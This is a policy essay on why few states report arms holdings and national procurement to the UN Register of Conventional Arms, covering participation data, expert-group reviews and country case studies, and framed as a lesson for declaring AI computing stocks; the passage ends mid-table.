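# Why states rarely report arms holdings and national procurement to the United Nations, and what this means for declaring AI computing stocks

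## What the register requests, what it only invites, and how many states answer

The United Nations Register of Conventional Arms is a voluntary system through which governments report each year the major weapons they have imported and exported. The UN General Assembly created it in December 1991. Wezeman, Béraud-Sudreau and Wezeman (2020), in *Transparency in Arms Procurement*, trace its origin to Iraq, which built up a large arsenal in the 1980s and used it against Kuwait in 1990. The first reports arrived in 1993 and covered 1992. Since then 175 states have reported at least once, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), which collects the reports and publishes them in an online database.

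The register is a confidence-building measure. It does not limit any country's forces, but is meant to reduce neighbouring countries' uncertainty about them. The Assembly hoped that openness would discourage excessive build-ups and give diplomats some warning when one was under way. A build-up concerns how many weapons a country has, which is a stock (the amount held at one moment). The register mainly collects data on weapons that move from one country to another, which is a flow (the amount added or removed over a period). Governments that wanted to be open about AI computing power would face the same choice between reporting the chips that cross their borders and declaring what they already have.

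### Requested and invited

In resolution 46/36 L, which founded the register, the General Assembly "requested" annual data on exports and imports. It also "invited" states "in a position to do so" to add background information, which Wezeman and colleagues call a lower level of commitment. The invitation chiefly covered military holdings, the weapons a state's armed forces possess at a given date, and procurement through national production, the weapons a state acquires from its own industry. It was to stand "pending further development of the Register", which suggests that the drafters expected the Assembly to request the two items later. Groups of governmental experts have reviewed the register every few years since then and have left both items optional.

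Neither the request nor the invitation is binding, and UN documents sometimes blur the two. A 2022 UN resolution refers to a single "request" for both transfers and background information. The current resolution, 80/28, adopted on 1 December 2025, separates them. Its text, reproduced in UNODA's *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026), the formal letter that opens each year's reporting, calls upon all member states to send transfer data "with a view to achieving universal participation". For holdings and national procurement, it calls only upon states "in a position to do so" and adds the word "voluntarily", although reporting transfers is voluntary too.

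The distinction between requested and invited items also affects nil reporting. A state that traded no arms should still send a "nil" report, and if it expects to trade none for some time, it can file a rolling one that lasts three years. UNODA presses for these because they distinguish states that traded nothing from states that did not report. It makes no such appeal about the optional items, so an empty entry for procurement could mean that a country has no arms factories or that it built 300 tanks for its own army and did not report them. A few states send nil returns on national procurement on their own initiative, as Austria, Bulgaria, Croatia and Switzerland did for 2005.

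Both levels use the same seven categories of weapon:

- battle tanks
- armoured combat vehicles
- large-calibre artillery systems
- combat aircraft, including armed drones
- attack helicopters, including armed rotary-wing drones
- warships
- missiles and missile launchers

Small arms and light weapons form an eighth group, which states have had the option of reporting since 2003.

According to UNODA's *El comercio de armas notificado en el mundo* (2023), a guide for the officials who fill in the reports, a transfer involves a change of title and control and, normally, physical movement of the equipment. A state that ships its own tanks to its troops abroad has not exported them. If it later sells those tanks to the host country, both governments should report a transfer, even though the tanks are already there. Each government decides by its own criteria when a transfer takes effect, and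 each year's report covers the previous calendar year.

### What the optional forms ask

UNODA's *Standardized form for reporting information on procurement through national production* fits on one page. Its rows are the seven categories, with separate lines for drones and shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles. Its columns are for the number of items, their description, and comments. The form for transfers covers more, including the other state in the deal and the state of origin if that differs from the exporter. The national production form has no column for origin, so states are not asked who designed the weapon or where its parts came from.

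States have reported holdings in similar tables, with at least one total per category. Detail beyond that varies greatly. In the returns for 2005, reprinted by the United Nations (2006), Brazil gave only a total for each category, such as 393 battle tanks and 1,294 armoured combat vehicles, while Canada listed more than twenty types and variants of armoured vehicle, with footnotes. A total alone is much less informative than it looks, because one category may include both a forty-year-old troop carrier and a new infantry fighting vehicle. For 2018, Wezeman and colleagues found that only 12 of the 18 states reporting holdings described the weapons at all.

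The forms also let each government decide what "holdings" covers. Finland counted only equipment belonging to formations and units in its command structure. Canada entered zero for its Grizzly armoured personnel carriers, and only a footnote showed that it had lent 100 to the African Union mission in Darfur and had 157 more in Canada that were out of service.

### The arithmetic of a stock

What the optional items add is easiest to see from the identity that connects them to the requested ones. For any category of weapon, over any year:

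*closing stock = opening stock + imports + national procurement − exports − losses and retirements*

Holdings are the first two terms, and reporting them is optional, as is reporting national procurement. States are asked to report imports and exports. No part of the register covers losses and retirements.

Two hypothetical states each have 400 tanks in January. During the year, State A imports 100 new tanks and scraps 100 old ones, while State B builds 100 for its own army and scraps none.

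| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 400 | 400 |
| Imports | 100 | 0 |
| National procurement | 0 | 100 |
| Exports | 0 | 0 |
| Losses and retirements | 100 | 0 |
| Closing stock | 400 | 500 |
| **Visible in transfer data** | **100** | **0** |

Both armies took delivery of 100 tanks, but the transfer data show 100 for one and 0 for the other. Once retirements are counted, the data are misleading as well as incomplete, because the state that appears to be arming has as many tanks as before, while the one that appears idle has a quarter more.

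State A is also at a disadvantage if it values secrecy, because its supplier reports the same 100 tanks as an export, which makes A's purchase public even if A never files a report. This is why UNODA can estimate that the register captures around 90 percent of the global arms trade by volume even though most governments do not report. Similarly, Wezeman and colleagues note that nine of the ten states that accounted for 90 percent of arms exports in 2015–19 reported their exports for 2018. In principle, that was enough to map what import-dependent countries were buying, but they add that actual reports are not accurate enough for this. No other government can report State B's deal, so the register has no record of it unless B reports it.

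The identity also shows which of the two optional items tells a reader more. Suppose a state reports its transfers and its holdings every year, but never its national procurement. Rearranging the terms gives:

*national procurement − losses and retirements = change in stock − imports + exports*

For State B the right-hand side is 100 − 0 + 0, so an outsider learns that home production exceeded retirements by 100 tanks. But if a state reports only what it buys from its own factories, an outsider cannot work out its total holdings from any number of yearly reports, because they never disclose the opening stock. Adding up every transfer since 1992 does not reveal the total either, because the opening stock is still unknown and the sum omits everything built at home.

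The sum is rarely this clean with real reports. The identity counts as exports only weapons that leave the armed forces' inventory, but the register also includes new weapons sent straight from the factory to foreign customers, and states seldom report whether an exported weapon was new or second-hand. Imports are a similar problem because some never join the importing country's armed forces. In the returns for 2017 published by the United Nations (2018), Belgium reported importing 63 Mirage F1 combat aircraft from France, with the remark that they would go on to the United States after maintenance, and Canada reported importing a battle tank from New Zealand for film or theatrical use.

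Reported holdings can also change for clerical reasons. Brazil attributed the changes in four of its seven categories between 2004 and 2005 to corrected information. It also attributed its larger number of warships to domestic production with a foreign partner, but entered "nil" for warships under national procurement. The rearranged equation therefore gives an estimate, and a rough one for some states, but this is still much better than having no figure.

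### How many states answer

Sources date the reports in two easily confused ways. The Secretary-General's annual reports and Wezeman and colleagues use the calendar year that the data describe, while UNODA's yearbook and its letters to governments use the year of submission. For example, a report submitted in 2024 covers 2023.

Participation peaked at 124 reports for 2001. For 2018, Wezeman and colleagues found 43 reports, from less than a quarter of the UN's 193 members, though technical faults in the database left the exact total somewhat uncertain. Twenty of the 43 reports contained some optional data. Eighteen states reported holdings and nine reported national procurement, with seven reporting both.

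The Secretary-General's annual reports include index tables that show what each government supplied. Counts from the tables for 2005 and 2017, together with the 2018 figures and those in UNODA's yearbook for 2024, give a short series.

| Calendar year described | Counted | All reports | With holdings | With national procurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | July 2006 | 101 | 25 | 17 |
| 2017 | July 2018 | 36 | 16 | 7 |
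| 2018 | August 2020 | 43 | 18 | 9 |
| 2023 | during 2024 | 69 | 15 | 5 |

The totals depend on when they were counted, because reports keep arriving after the deadline. The small rise from 2017 to 2018 may reflect only the extra year that latecomers had before the second count. UN sources also give different totals for the same year. The overview in the 2024 yearbook gives 65 reports submitted in 2024, against 74 in 2023. A later passage in the same chapter, which contains the breakdown used in the table, gives 69 for 2024. By February 2026 UNODA was giving 71 for 2024 and 75 for 2025. Late filing probably explains most of these differences, and none of them changes the findings on the optional items.

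The total number of reports is a misleading guide to both the fall in reporting after 2005 and the later recovery. Of the 101 governments in the United Nations table for 2005, 60 reported neither exports nor imports, many of them small island states. The other 41 had at least one transfer to report, compared with 31 for 2017. So while the total fell by nearly two-thirds, the number of states reporting transfers of major weapons fell by about a quarter. The recovery has a different cause, related to another treaty discussed below.

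The number of states reporting holdings has been steadier than the total, and it stayed low while the total rose. It fell from 25 to 16 between 2005 and 2017 and has not risen much above that since. A core of states reports holdings regularly. Thirteen of the sixteen that did so for 2017 had also done so for 2005, and the other three were Argentina, Czechia and Slovakia. Some other states report holdings only in some years. Belgium, the Netherlands and Poland reported them for 2005 and 2018, but the 2017 index lists Belgium and Poland without holdings and does not list the Netherlands at all.

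Reporting on national procurement has done worse. The number of states reporting it went from 17 to 7 to 9 to 5, and five states is under 3 percent of the UN's membership. All seven states that reported it for 2017 had also reported it for 2005. The figure of 17 is slightly too high because the table counts Estonia, whose form only lists the names of its vehicles and guns in the national procurement column, including Soviet-designed BTR-80s. In 2000, the UN Secretary-General had written of a "promising trend" towards more reporting on both items.

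The weaker verb probably matters, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because states report small-arms transfers much more often, and that item has the same formal standing. The United Nations' 2017 index lists small-arms transfers, holdings and national procurement together under "background information". In that index, 26 states supplied data on small-arms transfers, 16 on holdings and 7 on national procurement. For 2023 the numbers were 56, 15 and 5. Small-arms data also concern transfers, and an office that licenses tank exports usually licenses rifle exports too. Data on holdings have to come from the armed forces, which may be reluctant to publish them.

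The phrase "in a position to do so" does not describe the obstacle very well either, because many governments publish more at home than they send to the UN. Wezeman and colleagues looked for official military spending figures for 169 states in 2019 and found them for 147. In 138 cases, the documents were detailed enough to give some indication of procurement. Spending figures do not show how many weapons a state has, however, and a budget line called "capital" may include barracks.

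Most of the 23 states that reported only transfers for 2018 have no industry able to build many of the weapons in the seven categories. Their imports should therefore show nearly everything they acquire, so leaving national procurement blank hides little about new acquisitions. The missing procurement information is concentrated in the countries that make their own weapons, which tend to have the largest forces. Import reports also don't show a country's existing stock, which may be decades old.

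### Where the reports come from

The states that give optional data are mostly European. For 2005, 19 of the 25 states that reported holdings were European, counting Turkey; the others were Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, Kuwait and the United States. For 2017, 11 of 16 were European, and the others were Argentina, Australia, Canada, Japan and the United States. No African state reported holdings for either year. Twelve African states reported to the register for 2005, but all except South Africa sent nil returns on transfers.

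Reporting on transfers leans the same way, if less sharply. The 69 reports that UNODA received in 2024 break down by the UN's regional groups:

| Regional group | Submitted in 2023 | Submitted in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Western European and other states | 27 | 26 |
| Eastern Europe | 17 | 15 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 15 | 13 |
| Africa | 7 | 8 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 9 | 7 |

"Other states" in the first row include Australia and Canada. The groups in the first two rows supplied 41 of the 69 reports. Asia and the Pacific, which has several of the world's larger military rivalries, supplied seven reports on transfers of any kind.

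### The Arms Trade Treaty, which covers transfers only

Since 2015, the register's request for reports can be compared with a legal duty to report, which might be expected to do better. The duty comes from the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates the international trade in conventional arms and has been in force since December 2014. Under Article 13(3), which the Stimson Center (2025) reproduces in a review of ten years of reporting, each state party "shall submit annually" a report on its exports and imports, also by 31 May. The report may contain the same information as the state's submission to the register and leave out commercially sensitive or national security information. The article covers authorised or actual transfers, but does not cover weapons a state already has or builds for itself.

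The duty to report has raised reporting without making it complete. *Status of Reporting*, a presentation by the treaty's secretariat (Nijs, 2026), shows that 70 of the 115 parties that owed a report for 2025, or 61 percent, had sent one by late August 2026. The rate for 2015 now stands at 87 percent. Some of that gap will close as late reports come in (the count for 2024 rose from 72 to 78 in about a year), but rates have also drifted down for a decade. The share of reports that parties kept from the public rose from 8 percent for 2015 to 30 percent for 2025.

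The treaty's 61 percent response rate is far higher than the register's, which is about 36 percent. It is hard to say how much of the difference comes from the legal duty to report, because governments that dislike disclosure can decline to join the treaty and then do not count as missing. The two systems now receive similar numbers of reports. For 2018, Wezeman and colleagues counted 62 treaty reports, nine of them closed to the public, and 43 register reports. For 2025, Nijs gives 70 for the treaty and 72 for the register.

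They are close partly because many of the reports are the same document. Since 2022, a treaty party has been able to tick a box on its annual report to have the secretariat send it to UNODA, which uses it as the basis for a register submission. Parties did this with 31 of their 80 reports for 2021 and with 41 of 70 for 2025. The arrangement saves officials from filling in two forms about the same shipments, and UNODA credits it with part of the rise in register participation between 2022 and 2024. But the treaty's report covers only exports and imports, so a government that ticks the box and submits nothing else is counted in the register's total without having reported its holdings or national procurement.

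## The expert groups that left holdings and national procurement optional

The founders of the register meant holdings and national procurement to be optional only for a short time. Under the resolution of December 1991, the Secretary-General convened a panel of government technical experts, which met in 1992 to settle how the register would work and to report on the "modalities for early expansion", meaning the addition of more weapon types and of data on holdings and national procurement. The report of a later review (United Nations, 2000) describes these first years.

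Each expert group that reviews the register consists of officials from roughly fifteen to twenty-five countries, mostly diplomats with a few from defence ministries. They usually hold three sessions of a week or two and must all agree on the report. The Secretary-General passes it to the General Assembly, which normally endorses the recommendations in a resolution.

### From early expansion to a standing invitation

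The 1994 group was the first to review the register in operation. It discussed the register's further development at length but could not agree on any of the proposals. The United Nations account of 2000 does not name the governments that blocked the proposals. Without an agreement, the 1991 wording stayed in force, and the Assembly asked member states to send more views.

After this deadlock, the groups made more progress on a smaller matter, how to handle the data that states volunteered. The 1991 resolution had only required the Secretary-General to record this data and show it to member states on request. The 1997 group recommended publishing it in the Secretary-General's annual reports (United Nations, 2016). The 2000 group kept this practice but added that a state could ask the UN not to publish its figures.

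The 2000 group also discussed including holdings and national procurement "on the same basis as data on transfers". The Assembly had asked it to report on "the early expansion of the scope of the Register", and the group had some practice to build on, since 47 governments had reported holdings at least once for the years 1992 to 1998 and 29 had reported national procurement. Another proposal was to work towards expansion with national procurement alone, which could make the register "more balanced". Nearly nine years after the founding resolution, the group reaffirmed "the goals of early expansion", welcomed the voluntary reports and recommended no change in the status of either item.

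Later groups did expand the register, but only in its coverage of transfers.

| Review | Holdings and national procurement | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | No agreement | No agreement |
| 1997 | Volunteered data to appear in annual reports | Deadline moved from 30 April to 31 May |
| 2000 | Expansion reaffirmed as a goal; states may ask the UN not to publish their data | Simplified form for nil returns |
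| 2003 | Still invited | Artillery threshold lowered from 100 mm to 75 mm; shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missiles added; small arms invited |
| 2006 | Still invited | Warship threshold lowered from 750 to 500 tonnes; standard form for small arms |
| 2016 | Still invited, with optional forms | Armed drones added to combat aircraft; trial of separate reporting on small arms |
| 2022 | Still invited | Small arms placed alongside the seven categories |

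Small arms also began as background information but have since gained a separate place in the register. They entered in 2003, received a standard form in 2006 and went through two rounds of consultation, in 2009 and 2013. The 2016 group then moved them out of the background information for a trial period, and in 2022 the Assembly adapted the register's scope to match. The request to report them still applies only to states "in a position to do so". Holdings and national procurement have been on the agenda since 1992, eleven years longer than small arms, but have gained only a reporting form.

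The 2016 group considered a proposal to request national procurement data on the same basis as transfers, but recommended that the Secretary-General "continue to invite" the data. It made a separate recommendation in the same terms for holdings. States could use the form already in the UN's online reporting tool or any other method they preferred.

Resolution 77/69, the UN General Assembly's *Transparency in armaments* (2022), kept the reporting of holdings and national procurement optional. Its fifth paragraph "invites" states "in a position to do so, pending further development of the Register", to supply both, and mentions a "reference reporting form". The phrase about further development had by then been in use for thirty-one years. The same resolution set up another expert group to examine how participation in the register relates to the register's scope and use. Ebo (2024), a senior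 official in the UN's disarmament office, opened the group's first session in New York in December 2024.

That review did not lead to equal status for holdings and national procurement. Resolution 80/28 of December 2025 keeps the old condition and adds the word "voluntarily", which was not in the corresponding paragraph of 2022. The drafters of 1991 had expected the two items to gain equal status later, but stressing a second time that reporting them is voluntary suggests a move away from that goal.

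### Why an importer might call the register unfair

The argument for equal status is mainly about fairness. Its fullest version is in the United Nations report of 2016, and in steps it runs roughly as follows:

1. A state can add to its arsenal by importing weapons or by building them.
2. The register requests data on imports and only invites data on national procurement.
3. An import-dependent state is therefore asked to be more open about the same build-up than a state with its own arms industry.
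4. The Assembly wanted a "universal and non-discriminatory" register, and this difference is discriminatory.
5. States that consider the register discriminatory are less likely to report to it.

If all five steps hold, requesting national procurement would make the register fairer and also bring in more reports.

The 2016 group acknowledged that states buying from their own industry "did not have to provide the same degree of transparency" as those that depend on imports. Its members included officials from China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, who did not block the sentence even though all five countries have large arms industries. The UN's database is built on similar reasoning. When a country has reported both imports and national procurement, the database displays them together to help users spot a build-up.

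Whether the difference is discriminatory depends on whether the register is judged by its rules or its effects. Every government receives the same request and the same invitation, but the effect is unequal because some have tank factories and others don't. The group listed the charge that the register is "inherently discriminatory" among several possible reasons for low participation, but did not say whether it agreed.

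The fairness argument does not extend to holdings, because importers and producers both have arsenals and a request to declare them would expose both. The case for requesting holdings rests on the register's purpose, since it is hard to tell whether a country has accumulated too many weapons without knowing how many it has. This may be why the two items came to be treated differently. The original 1991 plan treated them as a pair, but the 2000 proposal to make the register more balanced and the 2016 proposal for equal status both concerned national procurement. On holdings, the 2016 group discussed little beyond the form. This is awkward because holdings are the more informative of the two, as the arithmetic of stocks and flows showed.

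Requesting procurement data in the same terms as transfer data would still leave producers less exposed than importers, because no foreign supplier reports what a producer leaves out. But a request would make missing entries easier to interpret. UNODA could press states without arms factories to send nil returns on procurement, and the remaining gaps would then belong mostly to producers that had chosen not to answer.

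### Does the imbalance keep importers away?

The claim that unfairness discourages reporting is the only step in the argument that figures could confirm, and at first sight they do. According to the United Nations report of 2016, an average of 42 states a year reported imports in 2008–11 and only 27 did so in 2012–15, while the number reporting exports held steady at about 31 a year. One would expect this pattern if importers felt badly treated.

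Other explanations fit at least as well. The imbalance has existed since the register began, so it cannot by itself explain why participation rose for a decade and then fell. Most of the missing reports also came from states with nothing to disclose. Nil returns fell from about 60 of 113 reports in 2007 (53 percent) to about 14 of 54 in 2015 (26 percent), which accounts for some 46 of the 59 reports that disappeared. A government that bought nothing abroad reveals no purchases by reporting, though it may still resent a neighbour that does not report what it buys from its own factories.

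A grievance that had existed for twenty years is also unlikely to have cut reporting in several regions in the same year. In Latin America and the Caribbean, the number of states reporting fell from 16 in 2011 to 6 in 2012, and the two European groups had their worst year in 2012. In May 2012, the UN introduced an online reporting tool that was available only in English. The report does not connect the tool with the drop, and governments could still file on paper, but an administrative cause of this kind looks more plausible than a sudden protest.

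Voting records also suggest that most non-reporters do not object to the register. From 2011 to 2013, 163 states voted at least once for the resolutions that support it, and none voted against. Yet 69 of the 163 sent no report in the years 2011 to 2015. Of these 69, 39 had reported at least once between 2005 and 2010, so they had known how to do it fairly recently. Even among the 96 states that co-sponsored the 2011 resolution, 24 failed to report. A government that objected to the register on principle could have abstained, and would have been unlikely to co-sponsor the resolution.

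This weakens the claim that equal status would bring the importers back. It does not disprove the fairness argument, because a register can be unfair even if that is not why states stay away.

### Security, sovereignty and the burden of reporting

Opponents of equal status can appeal to national security, and this argument is stronger for holdings than for procurement. The 2016 group recognised "security sensitivities" about holdings for some states, but did not record the same concern about national procurement. A full inventory by type shows an adversary what it would face, including how much a country has left after a recent war, whereas a procurement report shows only what the country added that year.

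The register's practice weakens this objection. A state may ask the UN not to publish its figures, though unpublished figures will not reassure a rival that cannot see them. It may also leave out a sensitive category, as some states already do with transfers, and the 2016 expert group considered an incomplete report more useful than none. By then 54 states had reported their holdings at least once, so many armed forces can evidently tolerate disclosure. But most of these states are European, and many have allies for neighbours, so their example is weak evidence about countries that expect to fight a neighbour.

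A more general objection, based on sovereignty, is that a government should decide for itself what to reveal about its forces. The founding resolution gives this some support, since it reaffirmed the right of self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter and said that transparency should take account of states' legitimate security needs. The objection would be strong against a binding duty to declare holdings, but the proposals of 2000 and 2016 were for a request, which would leave the decision with governments. Governments have been free to ignore the request for transfer data since 1992, and most now do. Ignoring a request can still hurt a state politically, because the state can be counted as failing to report, and some governments may want to avoid that.

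The 2016 group recorded a more practical worry, the burden of reporting, in its debate on small arms rather than in its discussion of holdings or national procurement. Some experts pointed out that many states import no tanks or aircraft but do import rifles. If the register requested small arms, these states would have to collect data instead of sending a nil return, and some might stop reporting.

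The same reasoning leads to different conclusions about national procurement and holdings. Most countries build none of the weapons in the seven categories, so they could answer a request for national procurement with another nil return. The work would fall on states with an arms industry, which generally have the staff for it. If holdings were requested, almost every country with an army would have something to report, which would be a considerable change for a small foreign ministry that now sends one line a year.

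### Would a heavier request reduce participation?

Many of the objections reflected a fear that asking states to report more would reduce participation. The groups of the 1990s had some reason to be cautious. More than 90 governments reported for each year from 1992 to 1997, which made the register one of the better-supported systems of its kind, and the experts did not want to put that at risk. The United Nations report of 2000 shows that they also discussed the opposite possibility, that including holdings and national procurement might raise participation. The 2016 group was still considering whether making the two items easier to report would help. Over those sixteen years, the experts had no test of either prediction.

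Both items stayed optional, but the number of reports still fell to 52 in 2012. This counts somewhat against the cautious view, because keeping them optional did not protect participation. Asking states for more might still have made the fall worse.

Small arms again provide the nearest thing to an experiment on whether asking for more data drives states away. In 2016 the UN began using a separate form to ask for data on small-arms transfers, and between 2017 and 2023 the number of states supplying these data more than doubled, while total participation also rose. The experts who feared that including small arms would reduce participation seem to have been wrong, but the comparison has a serious flaw because parties to the Arms Trade Treaty already had to compile the same data for the treaty's secretariat, so the UN's request required almost no extra work from them. No treaty of similar reach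 obliges states to compile data on their holdings or national procurement, so reporting these would require new work.

The lowered thresholds for artillery and warships are weaker evidence of the same sort. The register became more demanding in 2003 and again in 2006, and states still submitted 113 reports in 2007. But these were small changes to forms that states were already filling in, and a request for a national inventory would be a much larger change.

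### Why the experts think states do not report

Several expert groups have listed reasons for low participation. The 2000 group mentioned political and bureaucratic reasons, a lack of resources or awareness, armed conflict, doubts about whether the register alone was relevant to a state's security, and the register's existing scope. The 2016 group also considered scope, particularly the absence of small arms, as well as the charge of discrimination and technical difficulties in keeping records. The 2019 group said that some governments did not understand the register's purpose, and that others lacked the capacity, confidence or political will to report. It also listed reporting fatigue and security concerns.

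These lists are based on experts' judgement. The experts knew the system well, and many had dealt with reluctant ministries, but the lists do not measure how many states each cause, such as fatigue, keeps from reporting. The causes also overlap. An office that lacks staff looks much like one that lacks political will from outside, and a government may find it easier to plead a lack of capacity than to admit that it does not want to disclose something.

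The groups knew they were partly guessing. When the Assembly asked for views on the register after the 2013 review, only China, Germany, Jamaica, Lebanon, Qatar and the European Union replied in the next two years, according to the 2016 United Nations report. The 2016 group therefore attached a questionnaire on national reporting systems for UNODA to send out. But governments that do not answer the register's annual request may not answer the questionnaire either.

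Experience with other agreements on conventional weapons gives some support to the administrative explanations. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, names political will, reporting capacity and cooperation between government agencies as obstacles to reporting under those agreements. Agreements on ammunition stores or mine clearance do not have the register's imbalance between importers and producers. If they have similar reporting problems, the imbalance is unlikely to be the main reason states fail to report to the register.

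The lists are also of limited use for the two optional items, because they give reasons for sending no report at all. Most states that do report have shown that they understand the register, have someone to fill in the form and are willing to take part, yet the great majority still leave out national procurement. The average number supplying it fell from 21 a year in 2008–11 to 10 in 2012–15, while 25 states supplied holdings in both 2013 and 2015, about the same as before. Lack of awareness cannot account for that difference, but security concerns might, as might the fact that nobody has requested the data.

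### How consensus protects the invitation

An expert group's report needs the agreement of every member. If one expert opposes a change, the existing wording stays and the question passes to the next group. A single opponent can therefore block equal status for holdings and national procurement. The 2000 group considered six sets of proposed changes to the weapons categories, reached no agreement on any of them, and left the matter to "the next periodic review".

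As a rough illustration of how hard consensus is to reach, suppose that each expert has a 90 percent chance of accepting a proposal, independently of the others. The chance that all of them accept it is about 21 percent in a group of 15 (0.9 to the power of 15) and about 10 percent in a group of 22. Real experts bargain, follow their allies and sometimes give way in return for something else, so their decisions are not independent, but a larger group is still less likely to agree. This creates a conflict between the UN's wish for agreement and its wish for broad representation. The 2016 group asked for at least 20 experts in the next one so that it would represent more points of view, but each additional expert could also block a proposal.

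Which states sit on an expert group matters more than how many. India, Pakistan, Israel, Iran, China, Russia and the United States all had experts in the 2000 group. The 2019 group was smaller, with 15 members, but the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts Concludes Its Work* (2019) lists China, India, Russia and the United States among them. A proposal to request holdings or national procurement therefore has to satisfy some of the governments it would expose most. Those governments could also object on other grounds, since some states have long held that a register without nuclear weapons is incomplete.

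The expert groups work by consensus, yet they were able to extend transfer reporting to drones and small arms, sometimes after many years, because no member objected strongly enough to stop them. The consensus rule blocks changes that a determined minority sees as against its interests, which so far have included requests for stock data. Opposition to widening the register has not faded. In October 2025, Russia told a General Assembly committee that it was "skeptical" of attempts to expand the scope, according to a United Nations transcript.

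The General Assembly could bypass the expert groups. It adopts resolutions by majority vote, so a majority could change "invites" to "requests" without the approval of any particular arms producer. In practice it has waited for the groups to agree, with good reason. Governments can ignore a request, so one passed over the main producers' objections might not increase reporting. It would at least show which governments had declined to answer, which an invitation cannot do.

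## Germany, Japan, France and the United States: what reporting states leave out

A small group of governments does report, but even cooperative states leave information out. Wezeman and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), compared 14 countries that were involved in military confrontations or lay in regions where a build-up could easily raise tensions. Only Germany and Japan had both reported every year on transfers, holdings and national procurement and sent the UN a detailed breakdown of their military spending. The United States had reported holdings and procurement from the start, but only as totals. France usually gave more detail but skipped some years.

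### Germany and Japan

Germany's entry for 2017, in tables the United Nations published in 2018, gives nearly all the detail the form allows. It lists 579 Leopard 2 tanks separately from 215 of the older Leopard 1, and 130 Eurofighters separately from 88 Tornados. Under procurement, it lists 71 Puma infantry fighting vehicles, four Eurofighters and ten Tiger helicopters, with a zero in each remaining category. For missiles, however, Germany entered only a combined total of 1,349 missiles and launchers, then repeated the number in the column meant for descriptions.

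Japan's entry is longer still, with 13 lines for armoured vehicles alone. Almost every figure for ground equipment ends in zero, which suggests that Japan rounds to the nearest ten, while its aircraft counts look exact. Japan bought six Type-10 tanks in 2017. Rounding would turn those six into a change of ten or zero, so an outsider could not work out such a small purchase by comparing holdings from one year to the next.

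Japan reported neither the numbers nor the types of missiles it held or procured, citing "reasons of national security". *Japan wants arms transfer registration system augmented* (Japan Times, 1997) described the register as a joint initiative of Japan and its European partners, and reported that Japanese officials planned to propose widening it. Japan and other developed countries wanted it to include domestic procurement and holdings. Developing countries were opposed, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that importers were the ones pressing for equal treatment. *On the Report of the 2003 Group of Governmental Experts* (Donowaki, 2003), a statement to a General Assembly committee, called Japan one of the register's strongest supporters. This support makes indifference an unlikely reason for leaving out missiles, and makes Japan's security explanation believable.

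### Why missile numbers stay secret

Japan is not unusual in this. The 2017 tables contain holdings from 17 states, counting Poland, whose figures the index omits. Four of the 17 expressly withheld missile numbers, and none expressly withheld numbers for any other category. Several others reported missiles in ways that reveal little.

| State | Missile types | Missile numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | Not given | Withheld |
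| Australia | Named | Withheld |
| Canada | Named | Withheld, but launchers counted |
| Sweden | Named | Withheld |
| Germany | Not given | 1,349 in total |
| Greece | Not given | 1,676 in total |
| Spain | Not given | 904 in total |
| United States | Not given | 59,862 in total |
| United Kingdom | No entry | No entry |

Switzerland entered "1", with the remark "Some stingers". Lithuania, Romania and Slovakia gave both types and numbers, but only for short-range anti-aircraft missiles. None of the 17 states gave the number of each type of its longer-range missiles. An opposing military planner would need that breakdown, because an air-to-air missile cannot be used as an anti-ship missile.

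Missiles are sensitive because a force uses them up. A tank or a frigate survives most of the days on which it fights, and outsiders can count ships in harbour. A missile sits in a closed depot until someone fires it, and then it is gone. For one type of missile, roughly:

*days of fighting = stock ÷ (missiles fired per day − missiles produced per day)*

New production usually adds little to how long a missile stock lasts in a war. The Heritage Foundation's *The U.S. Defense Industrial Base* puts American output of the Standard Missile-6, a ship-launched missile, at 125 in 2023, or about one every three days. Suppose a navy has 1,000 missiles of some type and fires 20 a day. Without new production, it runs out after 50 days. Production at the 2023 rate would extend this by less than a day, so how long the navy can keep firing depends almost entirely on its opening stock. A rival that knew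 the size of that stock could judge how long it had to hold out, or how many cheap drones it would need to send to use up the missiles.

A government may be unable to raise arms production quickly once a war begins. Jones and Palmer (2024), in *Rebuilding the Arsenal of Democracy*, judged that US industry lacks the surge capacity to meet the military's production needs. *Ukraine, the US Defense Industrial Base, and the Elusive Crisis Era Munitions* compares four munitions whose output grew at very different rates after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The United States placed orders quickly after 2022, but production rose most for the munitions it had put on contract before the crisis. Peacetime orders, like stocks, therefore reveal something about how long a country could keep fighting, which may be why Japan withholds missiles from its procurement table as well as from its holdings.

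Canada's entry lists 24 launchers for Harpoon anti-ship missiles, two on each of its twelve frigates, and 96 launchers for a smaller missile, but treats the missile numbers as classified. The launchers limit how many missiles the frigates can take to sea, but the entry doesn't reveal how many replacements are kept ashore.

Even here, a government with full depots might deter an attack by publishing how much it holds. But if it published when stocks were high and stopped when they were low, it would reveal the shortage. Never publishing avoids that problem, and has few drawbacks when allies don't publish either.

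### Eight warships

For 2017, the United States reported procuring eight warships from its own industry but left the description column empty. Wezeman and colleagues found from government sources that the ships ranged from a 260-tonne coastal patrol vessel to a 100,000-tonne aircraft carrier. Without descriptions, a count of eight could mean anything from about 2,100 tonnes of ships, if all were the smaller size, to 800,000 tonnes, if all were the larger.

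The register's definition does not help much. It covers ships below 500 tonnes only if they can launch torpedoes or missiles with a range of at least 25 kilometres, so a lightly armed vessel of 260 tonnes appears to fall outside it. A reader who applied the definition would therefore have excluded a ship that the United States had counted.

Even "procured" is unclear without a description. For 2017 the United Kingdom listed three Type 26 frigates because it had signed contracts for them that June. Australia listed six Collins-class submarines and 989 Bushmaster vehicles, apparently all it had ever built of each type, along with 13 guns it had already given to museums. The descriptions and comments make these entries easy to interpret, but from the numbers alone a rival might have thought that Australia had acquired six submarines in a year.

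The American entry for 2023 has the same form. The US Mission to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), a 57-state security body, sent it to the other members in its *Report of international conventional arms transfers* (2025).

| Category | Held, 2017 | Held, 2023 | Procured, 2017 | Procured, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battle tanks | 5,228 | 4,114 | 0 | 0 |
| Armoured combat vehicles | 16,777 | 10,800 | 93 | 85 |
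| Large-calibre artillery | 5,711 | 4,798 | 15 | 18 |
| Combat aircraft | 3,712 | 3,612 | 78 | 64 |
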